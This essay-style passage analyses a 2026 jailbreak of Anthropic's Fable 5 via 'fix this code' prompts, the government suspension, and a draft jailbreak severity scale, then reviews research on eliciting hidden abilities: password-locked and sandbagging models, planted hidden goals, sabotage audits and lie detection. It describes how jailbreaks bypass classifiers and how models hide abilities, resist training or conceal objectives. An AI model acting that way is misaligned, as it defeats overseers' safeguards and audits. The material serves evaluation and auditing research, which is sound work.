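Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Fortune (2026) interpreted her view slightly differently, saying she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Anthropic says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. These descriptions are compatible, because a test that confirms a fix has to trigger the flaw in the unfixed program, and code that does this is already a small demonstration of an attack.

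Anthropic then tested weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because any competent model would find the known and planted flaws if they were easy to find. The risk depends on what Fable 5 would have produced if asked to "fix this code" on a program with a flaw that only a model of its class can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the report.

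### The government's case

Officials started from the premise that the underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands, which Anthropic had been saying since April. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might happen within a few weeks.

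This is a fairly good argument about findability. It doesn't require perfect safeguards, and a delay of a few weeks has some value if defenders use it. The premise that searching takes little effort is also hard to dispute, since the technique consists largely of three ordinary words.

The argument lacks a reason to think that getting past the safeguards gave access to the dangerous abilities. Officials reportedly said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded that the guardrails could be disabled. That could mean that the agency had found a universal jailbreak within days, which would be far stronger evidence than the Amazon report, or that it had only confirmed Amazon's technique, which would add almost nothing.

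Other parts of the government's evidence are just as unclear. CNAS mentions jailbreaks by "several other companies", and CyberScoop mentions one by another security researcher, but neither says what the jailbreaks achieved. The official who spoke to Axios referred to a jailbreak of Mythos, not Fable. That may have been loose wording, but the difference matters because the approved users of Mythos 5 already had most of the abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is therefore no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, and the government needed a separate argument about foreign access to justify withdrawing it.

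Some observers suspected the government had other motives for the controls. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March, after a dispute over contract terms. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the controls. The controls also didn't cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which CyberScoop describes as similarly able to find and patch flaws. This history is a reason to ask for the evidence, though it doesn't make the government's premises false.

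### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that the bypass was narrow, that other public models offered the same ability, and that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

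The later post adds an explanation of how the safeguards work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. A user who gets past the classifier may therefore still be inside the margin, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. It distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and from a universal jailbreak. In its view, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June were minor.

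The technique may be narrow in the sense that it unlocks only one kind of behaviour, but anyone can ask a model to fix any program, so the number of possible targets is enormous. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a stronger point.

The argument about halting all releases works only against the view that a jailbreak's existence is enough to justify withdrawing a model. A government could instead withdraw only models whose jailbreaks give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Few models would meet that condition, so releases would continue.

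Much of Anthropic's case also rests on its own account. Anthropic says that the government had offered only "verbal evidence", that the weaker models matched Fable 5, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". One commentary, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, credits CAISI with verifying that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, a claim Anthropic's post doesn't make.

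Moussouris is a partly independent witness. Anthropic chose her, but she says in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that the company isn't paying her. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter on 15 June asking for the controls to be lifted, but by her account they had not read the report. Their main claim, that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", doesn't depend on the report, because they use several leading models for defensive work every day.

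FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 withstood attacks that broke two rival models. This evidence is more independent, but it came out on 29 July, four weeks after the model's return, so it may be weak evidence about the safeguards in place on 9 June.

### The price of perfect resistance

CNAS points out that developers can't promise safeguards that nobody can bypass, because a classifier learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples and so only approximates it. Some prompts will end up on the wrong side. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every prompt. Like other impossibility theorems, the proof doesn't show how hard it would be to find a prompt that gets past a particular product's guardrails.

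Moussouris's objection is more specific and, for this case, more convincing. The prompts worked because they were legitimate requests. A developer can't block them reliably without making the model worse at repairing code.

Events in July partly support her view. When the new classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic concedes that this now happens more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos 5 and have to rely on the weaker answers. Perfect resistance is trivially possible, because a model that refuses everything has no jailbreaks, but each step towards it prevents some useful work.

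If officials did demand perfect resistance, they lifted the controls without getting it. That day, Anthropic repeated that probably no model can be made fully robust, and its new classifier still missed a small fraction of attempts that used a known technique. Perfect resistance is also a poor rule for regulators because every capable model fails it, so they can't use it to decide which one to withdraw.

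### The draft severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. CJS has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

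An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | existing tools do the same | it greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | a single vulnerability | many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | skilled prompting and many retries | one prompt, first or second try |
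| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | months of specialist work | already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. An output that helps only novice hackers scores lower on capability gain than one that helps experts. A stream of outputs also scores lower if an expert must sort through it to find the few that work.

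The assessor adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to write an SQL injection (a standard attack on databases) of the kind found in common tutorials. It is rated CJS-0 because an attacker could read the tutorial instead, although simply adding up the axes would give it points if it were easy to use and widely known. By contrast, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive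 tasks is rated CJS-4.

The rule also makes sense mathematically if the harm from a jailbreak is roughly the gain per use, times the number of targets, times the number of people who can obtain and use it. If the scores behave like logarithms of these factors, adding the scores amounts to multiplying the factors, which fits levels that grow exponentially. A gain of zero makes the whole product zero. Zero has no logarithm, so no ordinary score can represent this case, and the scale needs a separate rule for it.

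Under the rule, the difference between 0 and 1 on capability gain matters more than any other difference on the scale, because a jailbreak's other properties count only if it scores at least 1.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library used by many Java programs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

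In two of the examples, set in December 2021, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model, which then finds the Log4Shell vulnerability. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then, so the gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In a third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model, which finds the same vulnerability. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three examples, and the ratings differ only because the other available tools have changed.

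The 2021 case also shows why the power to raise a level exists. If the technique had worked only on that flaw and the finder had kept it secret, it would have scored 0 for both breadth and discoverability. The sum would then have understated the danger of giving an attacker an unknown way into a large share of the world's servers.

A flaw can have a low score and still be harmful. In the days after Log4Shell was announced, unpatched servers were at least as exposed as before, since the flaw was now widely known. A jailbreak that found it then would have added little because the information was already public.

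The baseline can change quickly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this only five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability.

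For any task that GLM-5.3 does as well as Fable 5, a jailbreak of Fable 5 now provides little or no capability gain. This correctly measures what the jailbreak adds. But a developer that releases a capable model with weak safeguards lowers the severity scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's models. A regulator who watched only the scores would miss it if attackers as a group became more dangerous while the scores fell.

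### Scoring the Amazon technique

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique has zero capability gain, which makes it CJS-0. If someone showed that it also uncovered flaws that other models can't find, the remaining axes would count. Breadth would be above zero because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Ease of weaponization would score lower because of the manual steps.

Discoverability is harder to score. Under the draft, a technique gets the top score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. On the morning of 12 June, the Amazon technique was trivially easy to find and, as far as anyone outside knew, confidential, so an assessor could have defended either score.

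That evening, Anthropic's statement described the technique as asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. By Monday, the press had published the exact wording. A discoverability score could therefore have gone from zero to the maximum over one weekend without anyone searching for the technique.

A better rule would score the easiest way to find the technique. If someone can find it in an afternoon, a reporter's silence protects nobody. Silence helps only when the technique is hard to find, and even then an assessor should date the score and expect it to change suddenly.

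### Who does the scoring

Developers have an interest in low scores, since a high one may lose them weeks of sales. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that when his organisation, FAR.AI, reports jailbreaks to developers, they listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. The rule that nobody may lower a CJS level helps less than it seems to, because a developer that scores capability gain at zero stops before adding up the scores.

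Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about ownership and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, control the scale. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the commentary's author is a founding member of that project. According to the commentary, American agencies for years set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, which ignored whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine mattered. The federal government has since replaced that policy. The CJS draft has a similar gap, because a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot could get the same score as a jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems.

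CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA assess each reported jailbreak by reproducing it, trying variants and running it against models from several companies. CNAS's four axes overlap with Anthropic's but include one called depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. This axis would reflect that the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 only partly succeeded.

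Government assessors wouldn't be neutral either, at least in a case like this one, where the administration was already in conflict with the company. The best protection against both biases is to have a party with no stake in the result repeat the comparison with weaker models. This is feasible because it requires only the prompts, the test code and access to the models.

Industry is still leading the effort to rate jailbreaks. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It covers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to adjust the definitions to suit itself, but the companies whose models need rating would still control the scale.

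### When withdrawal would have followed

"A jailbreak exists, therefore withdraw the model" is invalid as it stands. It becomes a reasonable argument with four further premises:

1. The jailbreak gives attackers a dangerous ability that they can't get from other available tools.
2. The attackers in question can find or obtain it, and use it, before the developer repairs it.
3. No milder measure would stop them in time.
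4. The harm prevented is greater than the harm done by the withdrawal, including attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model's help.

The evidence for the second premise was strong because the technique was so easy to find. The third premise is doubtful. CNAS lists milder responses, such as a patch or limiting access to users with a verified identity, and Anthropic could perhaps have routed all code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks. But a milder measure only helps if the developer takes it. CNAS reports that the government acted after Anthropic had failed to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately, and the official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic had turned down a request to pause the release.

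The first premise is where the public case for withdrawal fails. A government doesn't have to be certain of it, however. Let p be the probability that the jailbreak opens a dangerous ability to attackers who would use it within the next three weeks, H the additional harm if it does, and C the cost of a three-week shutdown. If no milder measure is available, the shutdown is worthwhile when

p × H > C

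If H were 200 times C, any p above 0.5 percent would be enough to justify suspending the model. An official who had just heard of the bypass on 12 June might have put p at 5 percent and reasonably chosen to act. Once it was known that Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit code, an estimate of 0.1 percent would have been easier to defend, and by the same calculation it would have been better to leave the model online.

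These numbers are invented, but they show that the most important evidence would have come from running "fix this code" on programs with flaws that Mythos 5 could find and weaker public models could not. If Fable 5 had found those flaws too, the first premise would have had direct support. If Fable 5 had missed them in repeated trials, the case for keeping it offline because of this technique would have been very weak.

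## Testing for abilities and behaviours that some prompt would bring out

Someone can paste a paragraph about nerve agents into a chatbot and ask for a copy. If the chatbot complies, the prompt has made it output dangerous text, but the person already had that text. In this trivial sense, some prompt can make a model output almost any text that fits into a prompt. A test of what a model knows or can do therefore has to exclude outputs that the prompt dictates.

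### Ruling out dictation

People who study whether a model has memorised a text from its training data, such as a copyrighted poem, have the same problem. Under one older definition, a model has memorised a text if some prompt makes it produce that text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, object that a model could then count as having memorised everything it can repeat.

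They propose comparing lengths instead. Let y be the text and x* the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly y when it always picks the most probable next token. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = (tokens in y) / (tokens in x*)

and in their experiments a text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. If a five-token prompt produces a 30-token quotation, the ratio is 6, and much of the quotation must have come from the model's weights. Dictating the same quotation would take 30 tokens plus the instruction to repeat them, which gives a ratio below 1.

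For random text, the pigeonhole principle explains why this works. If the model always picks the most probable token, each prompt has only one continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token texts as shorter prompts, so shorter prompts can produce at most about one in 50,000 of those texts. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried 100 random strings and found no shorter prompt for any of them. Ordinary language is more predictable, so they also tried sentences from news articles published after the models' training. They found no shorter prompts for those either, but on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, they found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

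The ratio doesn't distinguish memory from skill. "Count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a long output, and a model can follow it without memorising the list. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because their interest is in copyright. A safety test would include them, because a short request that yields a long, working exploit is dangerous whether the model remembered the exploit or worked it out.

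The researchers search for x* with a program that starts with five random tokens and uses the model's gradients to improve them. After a success it tries a prompt one token shorter, and after a failure it tries one five tokens longer. A verdict of "memorised" therefore comes with a prompt that demonstrates it, but "not memorised" means only that the program found no short enough prompt.

Even so, the program finds texts that simpler tests miss. When the researchers instructed a Llama 2 chatbot not to give famous quotations, it refused a plain request for one. Adding a few odd tokens to the request still produced the same quotation as before the instruction. The researchers also tested a Llama 2 model that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. Adversarial prompts that contained no information about the answers drew out 50 percent of them, compared with 57 percent before that training.

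### Putting the number of attempts into the definition

The compression ratio measures the length of a prompt, which says little about the effort needed to get the output. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, include that effort in their definition. They give a model the beginning of a training text and check whether it continues with the exact words that follow. The text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts produce those words at least once with probability p or more. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, this requires

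1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, or n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.001 and someone wants to be 90 percent sure of getting the text. They need at least ln(0.1)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,301.4 attempts, which rounds up to 2,302. For an even chance, they need 693. If a developer allows 100 attempts per account, a user with one account has a 9.5 percent chance of getting the text, and a user with 24 accounts has a chance of about 91 percent.

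An evaluator can calculate q without making all these attempts, because q is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the text, and one run through the model produces them all. Hayes and colleagues calculated q this way for 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in the training data of the Pythia models. The usual test, which makes a single attempt and always takes the most probable token, extracted 1.3 percent of the emails from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. With random sampling and enough attempts, the figure rose to about 9 percent.

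In one example, the usual test failed because the correct token was the model's second choice at a single point. Under random sampling, the whole passage had a 16.2 percent chance of appearing on each attempt, so 14 attempts would have more than a 90 percent chance of producing it at least once.

The number of attempts can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaks more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B in the single-attempt test, but GPT-Neo leaks more at every setting of n and p that Hayes and colleagues compared.

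With enough attempts, a model might also produce a text by luck. To check this, the researchers tested the model on emails it had never seen. They could extract 0.3 percent of these emails, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails, after 500,000 attempts with p set at 0.9. Most of the extracted text must therefore have come from memory.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has since applied the definition to a different type of language model. Hayes and colleagues suggest also using it for harmful outputs, but it does not fully cover that use because n counts repeated draws from one fixed prompt. An attacker can also reword the prompt, and will accept any wording of a harmful answer.

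### The gap between a test and later use

An ability is harder to define than a text because a model can show it in countless ways. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally says that a model exhibits an ability if it gives high-quality responses to a representative set of tasks. The model possesses the ability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For translating French words, a prompt that tells the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. Like the compression ratio, this definition excludes prompts that dictate the answer, but there is no formula for how much help a prompt may give.

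If such a prompt exists and an evaluator doesn't know it, the ability is hidden from that evaluator but perhaps not from others. Evaluators often have a few weeks before release, while users have months afterwards and may have better prompts. Users may also connect the model to tools or, if they have the weights, train it further. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition leaves out abilities that need further training to bring out, so it suits models that people can only prompt but is too narrow for open-weight models.

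A claim that a model lacks an ability usually means that certain evaluators tried certain methods and failed to bring it out. That failure is stronger evidence the more often those methods succeed when a model does have the ability. Researchers can measure this success rate by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it without using their knowledge of how they hid it.

### Abilities locked behind a password

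Greenblatt and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, on models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on examples or feedback.

A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in coding and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on problems from one subject usually unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

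A model can't learn to program from one example, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the ability. Evaluators can also use this kind of training to find out what the model can do without searching for the password that unlocks it.

The method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's for Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Poor demonstrations are a serious problem for testing any ability that exceeds what human experts can demonstrate.

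Evaluators who have no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In coding, this recovered most of the hidden ability, but only if the locked model already got enough answers right. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so gave few correct answers to reward.

Two further facts limit how far the results apply to abilities that nobody hid on purpose. In a toy task, very small models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that acquired it later. The researchers had trained most of their models specifically to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out.

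### An auditing game on deliberate underperformance

Evaluators of a real model don't know whether there is anything to unlock. The UK AI Security Institute tested this harder situation in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that underperformed unless a hidden condition was met and three that were honest. A blue team of similar size had to work out which were which.

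One underperforming model, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on many tests. Its password was a string of special tokens that no normal prompt contains. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a hacking test. Its password was an indentation of two spaces instead of the usual four in the description of its tools. The red team gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors.

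In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
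| Oak | underperformed on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The team probably exaggerated these figures, because the rules required at least 90 percent for a sandbagger and at most 50 percent for an honest model. By that standard, the team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.

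After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Even the team's correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where Oak was performing at its full ability.

Prompting misled the auditors, because Bible verses and other irrelevant additions raised some honest models' scores as much as they raised Cedar's, or more. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. Honest models would also do better under some prompt, so a better score under a new prompt is weak evidence of sandbagging.

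Training was far more effective. After fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, Cedar performed above the level its password unlocked, which raised the team's suspicion to 96 percent. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, so slightly more time would probably have exposed Oak.

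However, Oak's password raises its score by only 13 points, so some of the 35 must have come from the training itself. Honest models improved as well. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a science test, and the team continued to suspect it. On noughts and crosses, training on one demonstration raised most models to nearly perfect scores. The opponent always made the same moves, so the training had dictated a winning game that a model could replay.

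The type of demonstration also mattered. Training Cedar on one test revealed its underperformance on others, because it did so almost everywhere. This training did not work on models like Oak that underperform selectively, so an evaluator needs a correct demonstration of the specific task on which a model may be holding back.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure abilities, even if they can't tell whether the model was sandbagging. This is sensible because a risk assessment depends more on what a model can do than on why it failed earlier. A high score after training can overstate the risk from a closed model, whose users can only prompt it, but users of an open-weight model could train it themselves and get close to that score.

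Training may not always bring out an ability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) created models that resisted reinforcement learning in biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing well on related tasks.

### Audits for hidden behaviours

An evaluator testing for an ability at least knows which tasks to set, but someone looking for hidden behaviour may not know what kind of behaviour to look for. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways the developers didn't intend. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective.

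Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions. It often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. The most useful tools examined the model's internals or searched its training data, and outside auditors often have access to neither.

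Ten independent runs, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would include at least one success 75 percent of the time. The detection rate could be lower, because the auditor also has to recognise which of the ten reports is right.

AuditBench is a larger collection of such games. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour into some versions with example conversations that showed it and into others with documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which makes 56 models.

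An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best addition was a tool that had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. This raised the rate to 58 percent.

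When the agent had to write these texts itself, the rate was no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. So the technique was not enough without something to supply the agent with a wide range of prompts.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51 percent of runs on the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. With the best tool overall, the agent succeeded in 87 percent of runs on the easiest group, but no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest.

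An audit's detection rate helps in judging a clean result. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58 percent of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. If it catches 22 percent, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8 percent.

Some agents failed even though they had seen the evidence. One of the planted behaviours is to become more and more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Summaries from another auditing tool described exactly this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

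*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the same thing happened. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A human auditor who could read the transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

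The agent's own reports and average scores would have revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but it left these findings out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. An auditor who reads only the summary of such a test may miss sabotage that the agent found.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

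All these detection rates come from behaviours that researchers planted, and there are reasons to expect natural ones to be harder to find and reasons to expect them to be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training may leave less obvious traces. Auditors in an auditing game also usually know that there may be something to find, so they have a reason to continue after many conversations that reveal nothing.

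However, the researchers trained many of these models specifically to withstand questioning, and a natural quirk may have no such protection. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that reasons its way to underperforming might reveal this in its written reasoning. Their own models had learned to underperform directly, so they had no plan to reveal. But a model that reasons could also adapt to the audit, which would make it harder to catch.

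Some audits may fail because the researchers didn't plant the behaviour properly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a version of *AuditBench* based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed, and the paper's detection method then worked on all seven. An auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been largely right. Sheshadri and colleagues did check *AuditBench*'s main Llama models, and all of them showed the planted behaviour more often than the original Llama model did.

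The concealment may also be shallow. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, took 14 of the *AuditBench* models and used their answers to ordinary chat questions to train new copies of the original Llama model. When asked directly about hidden goals, the 14 models confessed in 22 percent of answers on average, while the copies confessed in 65 percent at their peak. An auditor who didn't know the secret could identify at least its topic from three random answers 78 percent of the time for the copies and 38 percent of the time for the 14 models.

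The copies apparently learned the secret more readily than they learned to hide it. Auditors can therefore train a copy that is more likely to confess, instead of looking for a prompt that makes the original model confess. But the gains were much smaller when the copy was a smaller Llama model or when the original had the stronger training against confession. As a check, Prasanna and colleagues copied a model with no planted secret. This copy produced almost no false confessions for 12 of the 14 secrets, but the rate reached 16.5 percent for the other two.

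Auditing tools can find natural behaviours as well as planted ones. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which found seven of ten planted behaviours, also found that Claude 4 models tend to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody can calculate what share of a model's natural behaviours an audit finds, because that would require a complete list of them, which researchers have only for planted behaviours.

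Published detection rates are most useful for comparing tools and identifying weak ones. A tool that misses most planted behaviours deserves little trust on natural ones. Even one that finds most planted behaviours may still fail on a model that recognises an audit and behaves well until it ends. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model does this reliably, so the detection rate for such models can't yet be measured.

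### The context a model is waiting for

Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) turn this worry into a research problem in *Eliciting bad contexts*. Suppose a model behaves well in context A but in some sense has information about a related context B in which it would behave badly, for instance by inserting a security hole into code. The task is to find B given A. They write that the problem feels "frustratingly concrete" because the answer is just a string of text, which anyone can check by running the model and reading its output.

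In this search, a solution is easy to recognise, at least when the bad behaviour is obvious. The search could help in several places. For example, an AI system that monitors another might ignore an attack when a certain signal is present, and finding B would mean finding that signal. Irving and colleagues expect that a solution would need access to the model's internals. One idea is to identify a pattern of activations that leads to bad behaviour and then search for natural text that produces the pattern. When they wrote, none of the approaches they considered worked.

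Irving and colleagues also concede that a model might know that a bad context exists without being able to construct one. For example, it might recognise genuine evidence that nobody is watching but be unable to invent a convincing case. Even an honest answer from the model would then show only that such a context exists. They doubt that this is most of the problem in practice and think that solving the other cases would already remove a lot of risk.

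A more serious difficulty is that a bad context exists for almost every model. One commenter on the post pointed out that enough optimisation of the input can make a model say nearly anything. By the commenter's figures, someone who controls the numbers that represent a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. If any such input counts as a bad context, every model fails, including one with no hidden intention.

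Irving and colleagues believe there is a sensible notion of a bad context that isn't a jailbreak, but say that it is subtle to define. A commenter suggested looking for contexts after which the model keeps behaving badly, rather than producing one bad output. Someone replied that a strong jailbreak might have the same effect, and that the definition should also restrict the inputs to those a model would meet without an adversary.

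The compression ratio excludes outputs that the prompt dictates, but it doesn't settle this either, because many jailbreaks are short and draw out far more than they contain. Counting only contexts that occur often in ordinary use would exclude most jailbreaks, but it would also exclude a context that occurs only once in all of a model's use, which may be the one that triggers the behaviour.

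## Judging whether a truth direction can serve as a lie detector

If an auditor could tell whether a model believes its own answers, they could ask it whether it has a hidden goal and check the answer for a lie, without having to find the context that brings out its bad behaviour. Truth directions, along which a model's activations for true and false statements separate, might make it possible to build such a lie detector.

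Using a truth direction as a lie detector requires all four claims in this table to be true. Only the one in the top row is an existence claim.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Some direction separates the true statements in a given set from the false ones | look for one |
| The direction also works on new kinds of statement | try other topics, negations and harder problems |
| The labels people have are enough to pick this direction out from others | find statements on which the candidates disagree |
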